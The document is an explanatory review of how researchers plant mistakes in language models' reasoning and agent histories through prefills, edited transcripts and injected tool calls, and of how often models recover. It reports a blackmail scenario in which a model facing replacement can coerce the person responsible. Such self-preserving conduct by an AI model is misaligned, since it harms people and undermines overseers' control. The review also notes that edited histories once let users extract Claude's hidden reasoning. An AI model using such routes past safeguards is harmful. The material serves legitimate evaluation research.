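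Newer Claude models also restrict edits to anything that comes before a thinking block. According to Anthropic's developer page *Preserved thinking*, each thinking block is tied to the system prompt, the tool definitions and all earlier messages. If an experimenter runs an agent for ten steps and then changes step 4, every thinking block after the change fails the check, and the API can reject the request. Since 9 November 2026, this has applied to every account using Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. Anthropic's help article *Preserved thinking* describes the change as protection against distillation, the use of Claude's outputs to train a rival model without permission. Before the change, someone who altered the messages ahead of an encrypted block could make Claude reveal the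 reasoning inside it.

Developers can choose to have the API drop the affected blocks instead. The request then goes through, but the model continues without its later reasoning. That is a second change on top of the mistake, so the clean control would have to lose the same blocks. Adding the wrong step at the end of the history is simpler because no thinking block comes after it. Anthropic allows developers to append a turn from another company's model there, as text and tool calls, and an injected `cancel_order(4417)` can take the same form. Researchers can also reach Claude through OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many providers and warns that whether Fable 5.1 rejects an edited history depends on the provider.

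OpenAI also keeps reasoning in encrypted items that developers can pass back but not read, according to its guide as of November 2026. I found nothing in that guide about prefilling the visible answer, so the evidence comes from users. In *Assistant prompt is ignored when generating completions*, an older forum thread about GPT-4o, the reply is that developers can supply assistant messages as history but can't have the model continue one.

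DeepSeek and Mistral are more permissive. LiteLLM's *Pre-fix Assistant Messages*, an undated page from a library that gives many providers a common interface, lists both as continuing an assistant message marked `"prefix": true`. In its example, a DeepSeek model receives "Argentina" as the start of its answer about the 2022 World Cup and continues with " won the FIFA World Cup in 2022." For any other service, including Google's Gemini, the quickest way to find out is to send a test request whose last assistant message ends mid-sentence and see whether the reply picks up at the next word or starts again.

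### What researchers do instead

If a model doesn't accept prefills, researchers can still put a wrong step in a finished assistant turn or in a tool call with its result. This is enough for most experiments on agents, but not for those that need an error in the middle of a thought. In those cases, adding a user message that asks the model to continue is a poor substitute for prefilling, because the model answers in a new turn. A developer who tried it with OpenAI's API complained in *Can the API continue generation exactly after the last assistant message* that the reply sometimes started again from the beginning.

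*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* used a different workaround for closed models that accept a prefilled answer but not prefilled reasoning. The researchers turned off the model's built-in reasoning and began the visible answer with an open thinking tag and the altered reasoning, which the model then continued. This imitates an open thinking block, but the model is writing where it normally puts finished answers, and it may be less likely to doubt itself there. The result also may not hold for an agent with its usual reasoning switched on. Models with open reasoning fields received the altered reasoning in those fields, so differences between the two groups could come from the placement as much as from the models.

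The workaround is unlikely to keep working on Claude. It needs a model that accepts prefills and can run with thinking off, and Anthropic no longer lets developers turn thinking off on Opus 5.5 or any Fable model. Asking the model to write its reasoning into the answer isn't a reliable replacement, because several recent Claude models may refuse such requests as attempts to extract their reasoning. Experimenters who want to place a mistake in the middle of a model's reasoning are left with open models, where they control the whole string.

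## How are the mistakes written, and how close are they to real ones?

Experimenters create mistakes by corrupting a correct step with a fixed rule, asking another model for a wrong step, replaying a real failure, or copying reasoning from a different question. The choice affects the results because a mistake that no agent would make at that point may be unusually easy to notice, and a step meant to be wrong is sometimes right.

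### Applying a fixed rule to a correct step

A rule that swaps the last two digits of an order number turns `cancel_order(4471)` into `cancel_order(4417)`. Gumaan wrote eight rules of this kind for a simulated office with twelve tools for contacts, calendars, files and messages. The rules include dropping a required argument, renaming an argument, making a tool's name plural, supplying the wrong type of value, writing a date the way a person would, and naming someone who doesn't exist. For a second test, Gumaan took a set of correct Python functions and made one small edit to each, such as flipping a comparison or deleting a return statement.

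Rules are easy to apply and repeat, and the experimenter knows exactly what changed and what the right step was. But rules produce only the mistakes their author thought of. Gumaan modelled the rules on errors that small models make. When Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, then acted freely in the same office, 18% of its actions were ordinary prose where the harness expected a tool call, an error that isn't on Gumaan's list.

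Wu, Kapur and colleagues measured how closely rules can imitate real errors. They trained small models on four-digit multiplication, read the models' mistakes, and wrote six rules to imitate them. One rule applies when a column adds up to 9 or 10, and swaps one total for the other. In 9,872 + 86,380 = 96,252, the leading column adds up to 9 with the carry, so the rule makes it 10 and the answer becomes 106,252. They then took 100 faulty solutions from each of three models and used the rules to sample 10,000 faulty steps at the point where each solution went wrong. Between 95.3% and 99.0% of the models' own errors appeared among the samples, token for token.

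Despite this close match, recognition dropped on natural errors, as it did on Sudoku. Gemma-3, the model with 99.0% coverage, learned to recognise 83% of rule-made multiplication errors but only 20% of natural ones. Wu, Kapur and colleagues attribute this to context, because the rules don't place errors in the situations where a model is prone to make them. In the shop example, a digit-swapping rule can alter any order number, whereas a real agent is more likely to cancel 4417 by mistake when the customer has mentioned both orders.

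### Asking another model for a plausible mistake

A second model can read the transcript and write a mistake that fits it. Von Recum and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct the reasoning so far and had it write faulty steps and invented facts. One problem asks for a two-digit number that, with a 5 placed in front, becomes 12 less than nine times its original value. The invented fact for this problem was that nine times any two-digit number is 10 less than the same number with a 5 in front, which is true of no two-digit number.

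Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) used a more detailed prompt in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They told the writing model to introduce one error that would produce a wrong answer if followed, and to keep the length and structure the same. They also listed good edits, such as shifting a decimal point, replacing multiplication with division, or turning "60% of" into "60% more than", and classed adding new steps or explanations as a bad edit.

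Tsui specified more of the details in advance. GPT-4.1 was given a question, its correct solution, the number of the step to alter and one of three kinds of error: misreading the problem, choosing the wrong plan, or carrying out a good plan badly. It returned the altered solution, a description of the mistake and the wrong answer. To confirm that the mistake carried through to the end, Gemini 2.5 Flash then worked out the answer that followed from the altered reasoning and the description. This produced 1,313 problems.

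A second model can write errors that no simple rule expresses, such as a plan that leaves out a step, and it can do so in fluent text. Its errors may still be too blatant, or in a style unlike the tested model's. Researchers who build datasets for locating the faulty step in a failed run have tried other recipes that address these weaknesses:

- *Instructing the agent to fail.* *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) describes adding an instruction to the agent's own prompt to make a particular kind of error, so that the agent writes the mistake itself.
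- *Tampering with a successful run.* In *Aegis* (2025), a model takes a run that succeeded and either alters what an agent reads before it acts or replaces its correct action with a faulty one.
- *Copying a known failure.* *CORRECT* (2025) pairs each successful run with the most similar failed run that people have annotated, and a model writes a comparable error into the successful one.

An experimenter using the first recipe for prefilling would have to delete the instruction before the agent continued, or the transcript would show where the mistake came from.

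### Replaying genuine failures

The most realistic mistakes come from runs that actually went wrong. The experimenter cuts such a run just after the mistake and lets a model continue from there. In the shop, the run could be a logged conversation in which the agent confused two orders the customer mentioned.

The mistakes can come from the tested model itself, but then it matters how they are selected. Tsui notes that if the experimenter collects only errors that the model left uncorrected, its recovery rate in its own turn is 0% by construction. Wu, Kapur and colleagues avoided this by cutting each solution at the first error, regardless of what the model wrote next. The mistakes can also come from a weaker model, as in the GPT-4o-mini trading runs that Menon and colleagues passed to newer models. Weaker models provide plenty of errors, but a stronger model might never have made them.

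Human-labelled data is a third source. Tsui took 448 faulty solutions from PRM800K, a public set of model-written maths solutions with each step labelled. For *MAGIC*, Wu, Seoh and colleagues (2025) had four vision-language models answer questions about photographs step by step. Four computer science students then judged 8,403 steps and rewrote the wrong ones, producing 2,700 corrections. To test a model, the researchers prefill the reasoning up to and including a wrong passage and let the model continue. Another model then judges whether any later step matches the human correction.

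Labelling is slow, and people disagree about what counts as wrong. The students' labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The scoring also depends on one person's idea of the repair, so a model that reaches the right answer another way may get no credit.

### Borrowing reasoning from a different question

Von Recum and colleagues also replaced a step with the opening of a chain of thought about one of 100 unrelated topics. Midway through the two-digit puzzle, the reasoning switched to how bias gets into machine-learning models. In the shop, the agent might switch from thinking about order 4471 to thinking about another customer's refund.

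Borrowing text is easy to do on a large scale, and nobody has to invent a believable error. But the borrowed text may be entirely true, in which case the model only has to return to the task, not correct anything. An agent is also unlikely to change the subject like this on its own. The method is better suited to testing how a model handles distraction than how it recovers from mistakes.

### Checking that the mistake counts

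An experimenter should first check that the step is wrong, especially if a model wrote it. For the two-digit puzzle, von Recum and colleagues give an example of a faulty step in which the new number is 500 plus the original, and also 12 less than nine times the original. This restates the problem correctly and leads to the right answer: $500 + N = 9N - 12$ gives $N = 64$. A model that continues from this step has no error to recover from, but the experiment would record a recovery. Gumaan's test for the Python functions is stricter because each problem comes with checks that a program can run. An altered function stayed in the set only if the original passed the checks and the altered version failed.

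The mistake also has to affect the outcome, which a wrong number doesn't do if no later step uses it. Tsui's check with Gemini addresses this, but the prompt described the mistake and asked Gemini to arrive at "the incorrect answer", which probably made agreement more likely. For agents, the experimenter can insert the mistake into a correct run and then execute the remaining steps. If the shop's database still ends up in the right state, the mistake needed no repair. A needless `get_order(4417)` would leave the final state correct, but `cancel_order(4417)` would not, because no later step in the correct run restores the order.

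The inserted call should normally use a tool that the agent has, with arguments the tool accepts. If a shop agent has no `delete_order` tool, calling it produces an error message, and the experiment measures how the agent responds to the error. Gumaan, however, wanted failing calls and confirmed that each rule triggered the intended error. The agent should also have a way to repair the damage. Without a tool such as `restore_order`, it can at best report what happened.

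Finally, the tested model should be able to solve the task. Tsui checked this by putting the mistake in the user's message. The 14 models then reached the right answer on 88% of the problems that GPT-4.1 had altered and 62% of those with genuine errors. On the remaining 38%, if a model fails to recover when the mistake is in its own turn, the problem may be too hard for the model. PRM800K problems are harder than the grade-school ones given to GPT-4.1, so the difference doesn't show that genuine errors are harder to fix.

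### What the tool returns after a wrong action

After inserting a wrong tool call, the experimenter can execute it, make up a result, or leave it unanswered.

Executing the call is the safest way to keep the transcript consistent with the environment. The experimenter runs `cancel_order(4417)` in a copy of the shop's database, pastes the output into the transcript, and lets the agent continue with that copy. Gumaan's office environment ran every inserted call, and the Python interpreter ran every altered function, so the Python error messages were real. Bu and colleagues replayed failed runs on a real desktop before the tested agent took over. The drawback is that the experimenter doesn't control the output. If the shop refuses to cancel an order belonging to someone else, the agent sees an error message instead of the false success the experimenter wanted.

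A simulated result gives the experimenter that control, and it may be the only choice when no safe copy of the environment exists. Gumaan needed simulated results to compare three responses to the same failed call: the real error, a false report of success and a neutral acknowledgement. The software built the false report from the call's arguments, because a standard message that named something else would have given the model a second clue. The experimenter also has to make the matching change in the database. Otherwise an agent that checks order 4417 will find nothing to restore and may sensibly move on, and the experimenter will count this as a failure to repair the damage.

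Leaving the call without a result avoids inventing one, but the model can't tell whether the cancellation happened. It might reasonably wait, repeat the call or assume it succeeded. Some chat services may also reject a history that contains an unanswered call. A missing result isn't a problem if the mistake is in a plan or a line of reasoning, because no tool has run yet.

### Does it matter who wrote the text around the mistake?

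Researchers call text on-policy if the tested model would plausibly have written it at that point, and off-policy otherwise. Silver and colleagues tested how much this matters for the text leading up to a mistake, using seven models and problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and MATH-500 (competition problems).

Silver and colleagues call the first 100 tokens of a solution a stub. In the on-policy condition, each model wrote its own stubs. In the off-policy condition, Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model than most of those tested, wrote one stub per problem for all the models. In both conditions, Llama 3.1 405B then put one error into the stub, and the tested model continued as though it had written everything so far. Llama 3.1 405B also compared each final answer with the correct one.

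The table gives each model's success rate without a mistake, then its success rate after the mistake as a percentage of the first rate. A value of 100% would mean that the mistake did not lower the overall success rate.

| Model | GSM8K: success without a mistake | Share kept, off-policy stub | Share kept, on-policy stub | MATH-500: success without a mistake | Share kept, off-policy stub | Share kept, on-policy stub |
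|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10% | 12% | 59.0% | 35% | 31% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 10% | 11% | 45.4% | 25% | 32% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 18% | 13% | 57.8% | 48% | 44% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 25% | 70% | 85.5% | 59% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 48% | 45% | 75.0% | 69% | 70% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41% | 44% | 85.1% | 63% | 63% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 90% | 93% | 91.9% | 98% | 98% |

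For six of the seven models, the source of the stub made little difference, with gaps of seven points or less in both directions. The exception was QwQ, one of the two models trained to reason at length. On GSM8K, it kept 70% of its success when it continued its own stub and 25% when it continued Llama's. On GSM-Symbolic, which rewrites GSM8K problems with different details, it solved 70% of problems from its own stubs and 30% from Llama's. Silver and colleagues read its answers and found that whether QwQ started its usual self-checking depended on the style of the stub. R1, the other reasoning model, checked itself whichever stub it received.

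Testing QwQ only with another model's text would therefore have badly underestimated its ability to recover. Using a single off-policy stub for every model can put one at a disadvantage because of a mismatch in style, even though they all get the same mistake.

The comparison doesn't show whether a model's own mistakes are harder to fix than someone else's. Llama wrote the errors in the on-policy stubs too, so only the surrounding text was on-policy. Each on-policy stub also had its own error, so the two conditions differ in both the mistake and the style. Silver and colleagues say their errors may have been artificially easy to recover from. In several of the examples they print, the error is a misquoted number from the question. One stub has 20 servings of ice cream in a carton instead of the 15 given in the question, so the model only has to reread the question to correct it.

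As an improvement, they propose using a wrong continuation to which the tested model itself gives a high probability. They couldn't do this because the hosted services they used didn't show token probabilities.

### Handwritten and resampled sentences

Macar and colleagues came closer to this by having the tested model write the inserted sentence. They stopped a chain of thought at a chosen point, sampled many next sentences from the same model, and kept those with the meaning they wanted. They compared these sentences with handwritten ones, ones from other models, and ones the same model had written in other runs.

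In the scenario, a model acting as an email assistant at a fictional company learns that it faces replacement and has a chance to blackmail the person responsible. The sentences expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns or suggested a pause, and were meant to prevent the blackmail. Sentences from the three off-policy sources changed the blackmail rate very little on average. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and, for some targets, eliminated blackmail completely.

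Macar and colleagues also examined the text immediately around each insertion. In the blackmail scenario, the model continued as if nothing had been inserted after 24.5% of handwritten sentences, 26.1% of other models' sentences and 27.6% of its own sentences from other runs, but after only 11.4% of resampled sentences. An inserted sentence therefore had to fit the point the reasoning had reached, as well as match the model's style. This weakens the case for taking mistakes from the model's other runs.

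This pattern reversed on mathematics problems, where models ignored 9.2% of handwritten sentences and 32.3% of resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context than changes of strategy do. So handwritten mistakes may be more acceptable for testing arithmetic than for testing an agent's decisions, although the sentences inserted in this experiment were not meant to be factual mistakes.

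Applying resampling to mistakes would mean sampling the next step until the model got it wrong. If the model errs at that step with probability $p$, this takes $1/p$ attempts on average, or 50 attempts when $p$ is 2%. But experimenters usually choose tasks the model can solve, where $p$ may be close to zero and there may be no on-policy mistake to find. They then have to choose between a realistic error and a task that the model can reliably solve.

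### Matching the kinds and positions of real errors

A convincing mistake can still be of a kind that rarely occurs. *DataTrace* (2026) tested how well three OpenAI models found the cause of injected faults and real incidents in data pipelines, the programs that move and transform data. GPT-5 named the right cause first in 43% of the injected cases and 70% of the real ones, compared with 19% and 45% for GPT-5-mini and 11% and 10% for GPT-4o-mini. The models ranked in the same order on both sets, but the kinds of fault didn't overlap at all. The real faults were almost entirely logic errors that produced no error message, while the injected ones included structural faults.

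This evidence is thin because it covers only ten real incidents and three models, and the faults were in pipelines rather than in the agents' own histories. Still, it shows that tests with injected faults can rank models correctly while giving the wrong success rates. The injected faults were harder than the real ones for the two stronger models, so artificial errors are not always easier.

*Conformal Agent Error Attribution* reports that in Who&When, a set of 184 real agent failures labelled by people, the decisive mistake tends to come early in the run. Von Recum and colleagues spread their mistakes evenly through the reasoning and found that the early ones did more damage. If real reasoning mistakes also come early, evenly spaced ones will understate the harm.

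## Do models recover from a wrong step in their own reasoning?

Published results range from almost complete recovery to almost none. Von Recum and colleagues found that open reasoning models usually still reach the right answer after a single edit to their chain of thought. But when Li and Goyal (2025), in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, inserted a passage about a different question, the model with the best maths scores recovered only a third of the time. The studies differ in what they insert, how much they insert, and how much correct reasoning comes before it, which probably explains most of the conflict.

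### One altered step

Von Recum and colleagues tested nine open models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, on seven kinds of edit. Two edits, a valid step from another model and a paraphrase of everything so far, kept the reasoning correct. Two added noise, one by scattering random characters through the step until they made up a third of it and the other by replacing the step with a Wikipedia paragraph. The other three were the faulty step, the invented fact and the opening of an unrelated chain of thought. The researchers made each edit at five positions and generated eight continuations of every edited trace, about 2.9 million in total.

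The models recovered almost completely in mathematics, science and logic. The smallest model did worst, and edits 10% of the way through the reasoning were more harmful than later ones. EXAONE-Deep-32B and QwQ-32B still solved more than 99% of problems after five faulty steps separated by some of their own reasoning.

The main score makes recovery look a little better than it is, because only a majority of the eight continuations need to be right. A model whose continuations are right 80% of the time on every question would score about 94%.

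Recovery depended much more on which model continued the trace than on which model started it. When QwQ-32B continued edited traces from the smallest model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, it recovered on 97.1% of questions. The small model recovered on 65.3% when it continued its own traces and 67.1% when it continued QwQ-32B's.

Recovery can take a lot of extra text, but usually much less after a mistake than after irrelevant text. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph lengthened traces by 218% to 239%, averaged over the models, depending on its position. A faulty step lengthened them by 9% to 32% in every model except Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which wrote about five times as much after almost any edit.

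### Expressions of doubt

Von Recum and colleagues think that models recover largely by expressing doubt, in phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". They had another model label each of the 20 sentences after an edit as doubtful or not. Doubt rose sharply after noise and misleading edits, rose less after a correct step from another model, and returned to its usual level within about five sentences. One model, for example, immediately objected to the invented fact about multiplying by 9 and went back to the equation in the problem.

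The paraphrase had the opposite effect. Ordinary reasoning expressed doubt in 15.3% of sentences, compared with 6.8% in the paraphrased text and 7.6% in the models' continuations of it. In seven of the nine models, the traces were also 22% to 62% shorter. This is consistent with the paraphrase doing harm by removing the hedges that prompt a model to check its work, but a paraphrase also changes many other things about the text.

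Von Recum and colleagues tested this more directly on the logic problems by adding the word "Wait" straight after the edit. When the edit was unrelated reasoning placed 10% of the way through, adding "Wait" raised the recovery rate by 20.5 points, averaged over models. The gain was 7 to 11 points at later positions. When the edit was a faulty step, the gain was less than one point at every position, perhaps because recovery was already high. Prompting doubt clearly helps a model return from a digression, but the evidence that it helps with factual mistakes is weak.

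When a model expresses doubt, that doesn't show it has found an error, either. One model wrote "Wait" even when the inserted step was correct, then checked the step and accepted it.

### A passage about another question

Li and Goyal tested 15 open models of similar sizes on mathematics, and 14 of them on coding. They created a distraction by taking the first 20% of each model's reasoning on a different question and putting "Wait. Let me think" in front of it. They inserted this passage at one of five points in the model's own correct reasoning, and the model continued from there. A model that carried on with the inserted passage would answer the wrong question.

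On questions that every model had solved in all eight attempts, average recovery was 74.9% in maths and 59.1% in coding. A model's general ability predicted its recovery poorly. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9% on the maths benchmarks and recovered 98.4% of the time, while AM-Thinking-32B averaged 82.6% and recovered 33.4% of the time. Li and Goyal attribute these differences partly to how developers train the models after pretraining.

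The table shows the percentage of maths questions on which each of five of the models recovered, by how far through the model's own reasoning the passage came. In the last column, the passage came immediately after the first paragraph of the model's original reasoning.

| Model | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 0%, first paragraph kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 97.0 | 99.5 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
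| R1-Qwen-32B | 21.0 | 70.5 | 78.5 | 90.5 | 88.5 | 74.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 53.0 | 79.5 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 91.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32.5 | 74.5 | 88.5 | 81.0 | 82.5 | 75.0 |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 16.5 | 29.0 | 36.5 | 41.0 | 44.0 | 55.0 |

Every model in the table did worst when the passage came at the start. Models usually begin by restating the question, and Li and Goyal suggest that this restatement anchors the later reasoning, although it adds no information to the user's message. Keeping the first paragraph helped greatly when the passage came at the start. But it lowered recovery in 11 of the 15 models when the passage came 80% of the way through, in one case from 95.5% to 66.0%, so anchoring can't be the whole explanation.

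### Recognising a bad thought and recovering from it

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, compared two abilities on the same texts. They used five versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and questions in mathematics, science and coding. There were four kinds of unhelpful thought:

- rambling that contains nothing about the problem
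- reasoning about an unrelated question
- reasoning about a slightly altered version of the question
- an attempt at the right question that ends in a wrong answer

In the recognition test, the models read the question and the thought and judged whether the thought was useful. Larger models were better at this, and most models easily spotted rambling and unrelated reasoning. They were poor at spotting incorrect solutions, even for questions they could usually solve from scratch.

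In the recovery test, the model's thinking block began with the same thought, and the model continued from there. Accuracy fell for every kind of thought, by up to 92% of its original value. It fell sharply even for unrelated reasoning, which the larger models had recognised almost perfectly.

The recognition test was much easier in one respect, because its instructions told the model what kind of fault to look for, while the recovery test gave no hint that anything was wrong. But the lack of a warning doesn't explain much, since adding an instruction to look for and correct mistakes changed accuracy by no more than 5 points in either direction. Ending the inserted text with "But wait, let me think again" worked better. It added 15 to 34 points when the inserted text was an incorrect solution or full-length reasoning about the altered question, but accuracy was still about half its normal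 level or lower.

Yang and colleagues found that larger models did worse than smaller ones when the inserted text was the first 10% of an unrelated trace. The smallest model's accuracy was 1.3 times that of the largest, and two other model families showed similar trends. With complete unrelated traces, model size made little difference.

Yang and colleagues also read 30 successes and 30 failures of the 70-billion-parameter model on these short, unrelated thoughts. In 28 of the failures, the model continued the unrelated reasoning. It stopped to reconsider at least once in 29 of the 30 failures, but only to check a detail of the wrong problem. So counting words like "wait" can make a model seem to be recovering when it is not.

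### Three outcomes, and how difficulty shifts them

Jia and Mu altered one step in a correct solution, at a quarter, half or three quarters of its length, and removed everything after it. They sorted the model's continuations into three outcomes. In silent bypass, the model goes on reasoning correctly without mentioning the mistake. In self-correction, it points out the mistake and rejects it. In error propagation, it follows the mistake to a wrong answer.

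They used questions that each model had already solved from GSM8K, MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). In GSM8K, they changed a number or an arithmetic operation. In the other two, they made edits such as confidently asserting a wrong option or ruling out the right one. The first figure in each cell is the share of continuations that followed the mistake, and the figure in brackets is the model's accuracy on the whole dataset before any edits.

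| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 3.9% (86.5%) | 22.3% (74.8%) | 40.9% (57.9%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.4% (55.3%) | 62.8% (40.8%) | 65.5% (40.1%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% (38.5%) | 2.7% (52.4%) | 16.8% (20.2%) |

Gemma and Llama followed mistakes more often on datasets where they were less accurate. The third model, the only one trained to reason at length, followed mistakes much less often than the other two on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. It did not consistently follow mistakes more often where it was less accurate, but Jia and Mu kept only its longer solutions, which changed the mix of questions.

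The comparison across datasets is flawed because the kind of mistake changed along with the difficulty, so Jia and Mu ran the missing combinations on Gemma. Gemma followed only 6.5% of the verbal mistakes they put into GSM8K problems. It followed 64.5% of the changed numbers they put into the multi-step arithmetic problems of BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 3.9% on GSM8K. They conclude that task difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains, and the type of mistake for 0.8%.

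That split probably understates the importance of the type of mistake. On the same arithmetic problems, Gemma followed only 18.6% of verbal mistakes, a 46-point gap due to type alone. The statistical model also treats these arithmetic problems as a separate, highest level of difficulty. The comparison among 29 MMLU subjects is more convincing because the question format and the types of mistake stayed the same. Gemma followed 7.5% of mistakes in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts.

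Later mistakes did less harm here too. Across all three datasets, Gemma followed 33.5% of mistakes placed a quarter of the way through and 22.5% of those placed three quarters of the way through.

### Why a right answer doesn't show that the model noticed

Suppose the shop agent's reasoning contains the wrong order number, 4417, but the agent then cancels the correct order by calling `cancel_order(4471)`. It may have caught the error without saying so, or it may have copied the number from the customer's message without using the faulty sentence. The shop's database ends up the same in both cases.

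This ambiguity affects most of the recoveries on easy problems. On GSM8K, Jia and Mu counted 94.5% of Gemma's continuations as silent bypass and 1.6% as self-correction. They read this as a sign that the model can solve such problems without relying on its written reasoning. If so, the wrong step did no damage because the model didn't use it to reach the answer, and the experiment reveals little about the model's ability to find errors.

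Silent bypass is also hard to distinguish from self-correction. Jia and Mu had Claude Haiku classify the continuations, then reclassified the successful ones using four different sets of instructions. The share counted as silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%. The number of continuations that followed the mistake did not change, because they reclassified only the successes. Two human annotators agreed on 97.4% of a sample of 500, and their labels showed that Haiku had counted too many self-corrections under its original instructions.

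Even the third outcome, error propagation, is less certain than it looks. In a random sample of the BIG-Bench Hard continuations, the annotators found it in 24%, compared with 44% under Jia and Mu's own labels. The ranking of the datasets didn't change.

Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, interpreted a similar behaviour in nearly the opposite way. They opened the thinking block with a small arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, and scored the conclusion of the thinking separately from the final answer. In one case, the thinking ended at $20, but the final answer was $18, which is correct. Three versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, ended their thinking on a wrong answer and then gave the correct one in 55% to 78% of GSM8K problems. They openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B, by contrast,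 openly recovered in 42.7% of GSM8K problems and 81.9% of the harder MATH-500 problems.

Phan and colleagues call the first pattern hidden self-correction and believe that the models detect the error internally. The models might instead solve the problem again when they write the answer. To test this, the researchers hid the question from the model in one experiment and made the answer begin with "Based on my thinking above" in another. The pattern persisted in both, which weakens the alternative explanation but doesn't rule it out, because a reasoning trace often repeats enough of the question for the model to solve it again.

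Their other evidence comes from the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. They took the average difference between activations in silent recoveries and in ordinary correct runs, and added it to the model's activations as it wrote. On the altered GSM8K problems, this raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting the difference lowered accuracy to just over 50%. Changing how well the model finds errors in this way is better evidence that it detects them than a right answer alone. But Qwen3-4B is also the model that most often corrects errors openly, so this result doesn't settle what the DeepSeek models were doing.

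A model's internal activations can also contain a signal that its reasoning is wrong, even when the model still gives the wrong answer. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a simple classifier on these activations to tell correct reasoning from incorrect. The classifier scored a randomly chosen correct trace higher than an incorrect one 95% of the time. Yet the models rated their confidence in wrong reasoning at 4.55 out of 5 on average, close to the 4.87 they gave correct reasoning. Yuan and colleagues couldn't use the signal to fix the errors.

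A right answer alone doesn't show that a model noticed an error. The strongest evidence usually available is a continuation that names the specific error, checked against a clean control. Yang and colleagues read 30 successes. In 16, the model identified that it was working on the wrong question. In 9, it returned to the right question only when writing its response, and in the other 5 it got the right answer by chance.

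### Why the studies disagree

| | von Recum and colleagues | Li and Goyal | Yang and colleagues | Jia and Mu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted text | One step, or a paraphrase of everything so far | The first 20% of a trace | 10% to 100% of a trace | One altered step |
| Source | Mostly another model | The tested model, on another question | Mostly versions of DeepSeek-R1 | Edits of seven set types |
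| Position in the model's own reasoning | 10% to 90% | 0% to 80% | Before any of it | 25% to 75% |
| Questions | Solved by all the models | Solved eight times out of eight by all the models | Not limited to questions the model had solved | Solved by the tested model |
| Main result | Near-complete recovery | 74.9% recovery in maths, 59.1% in coding | Accuracy down by up to 92% | Gemma followed 4% to 41% of mistakes |

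The position of the distraction explains a good deal of the difference between these results. In Li and Goyal's experiment, R1-Qwen-32B's recovery rate was 21.0% when the distraction came first, about as low as for Yang and colleagues' models. With the same questions and kind of distraction, it was 90.5% when the distraction came 60% of the way through the reasoning, fairly close to the rate for von Recum and colleagues' models. Yang and colleagues always inserted the thought before the model had written anything, whereas von Recum and colleagues never made an edit before the 10% point.

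The kind of text matters at least as much. A wrong number leaves the original task in place, so the model can find the error by comparing it with the question or with its own earlier steps. A passage about another question introduces a different task, and each sentence follows sensibly from the last, so checking the arithmetic won't reveal the problem. The DeepSeek models that Phan and colleagues tested often gave a right answer after an arithmetic error at the very start, whereas R1-Qwen-32B mostly failed to recover from a digression.

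Von Recum and colleagues' results include a similar case of fragile recovery. Adding "Wait" improved recovery from unrelated reasoning by 20.5 points at the 10% position, so recovery without it was at most 79.5% on average. Of their edits, this one most resembles Li and Goyal's, and the weak recovery fits with Li and Goyal's findings.

*Length* seems to matter less, at least for passages of the size Li and Goyal used. They repeated the maths test with 40% of the unrelated trace instead of 20%, on a harder set of questions chosen separately for each model. Over the first four positions, average recovery across the 15 models fell from about 51% to 47%. Yang and colleagues' incorrect solutions are a more extreme case, because they run to a final answer and the model only has to close the thinking block and repeat that answer.

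Recovery rates depend on how difficult the questions are and how they were filtered. Li and Goyal's average recovery rate for mathematics was 74.9% on questions that every model reliably solved and about 54% on the harder set. Some of that drop comes from questions the models often get wrong anyway. Von Recum and colleagues kept only questions that even their smallest model had solved, which made recovery easier. Filtering can't explain AM-Thinking-32B's 33.4% recovery rate, though, because the model had solved every one of those questions in all eight attempts.

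The choice of models also accounts for part of the gap. The two worst performers in Li and Goyal's maths test, AM-Thinking-32B and LIMO-32B, weren't in von Recum and colleagues' study. But QwQ-32B was in both, and it recovered from nearly all the wrong steps in von Recum and colleagues' study and from 79.7% of the distractions in Li and Goyal's, so the choice of models can't explain the whole gap.

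Li and Goyal found that it made little difference whether the distracting reasoning came from the model itself or from other models. AM-Thinking-32B recovered 33.4% of the time from its own reasoning about another question and 33.9% of the time from other models' reasoning.

Larger models seem better at correcting a factual mistake, but not at ignoring a digression. In *MAGIC*, where Wu and colleagues prefilled real mistakes about photographs, Qwen2.5-VL produced the human correction in 35.0% of cases with 7 billion parameters, 41.4% with 32 billion and 46.9% with 72 billion. This score counts a recovery only if the model states the correction, and it isn't comparable with the final-answer rates above. In Yang and colleagues' test with short digressions, larger models did worse.

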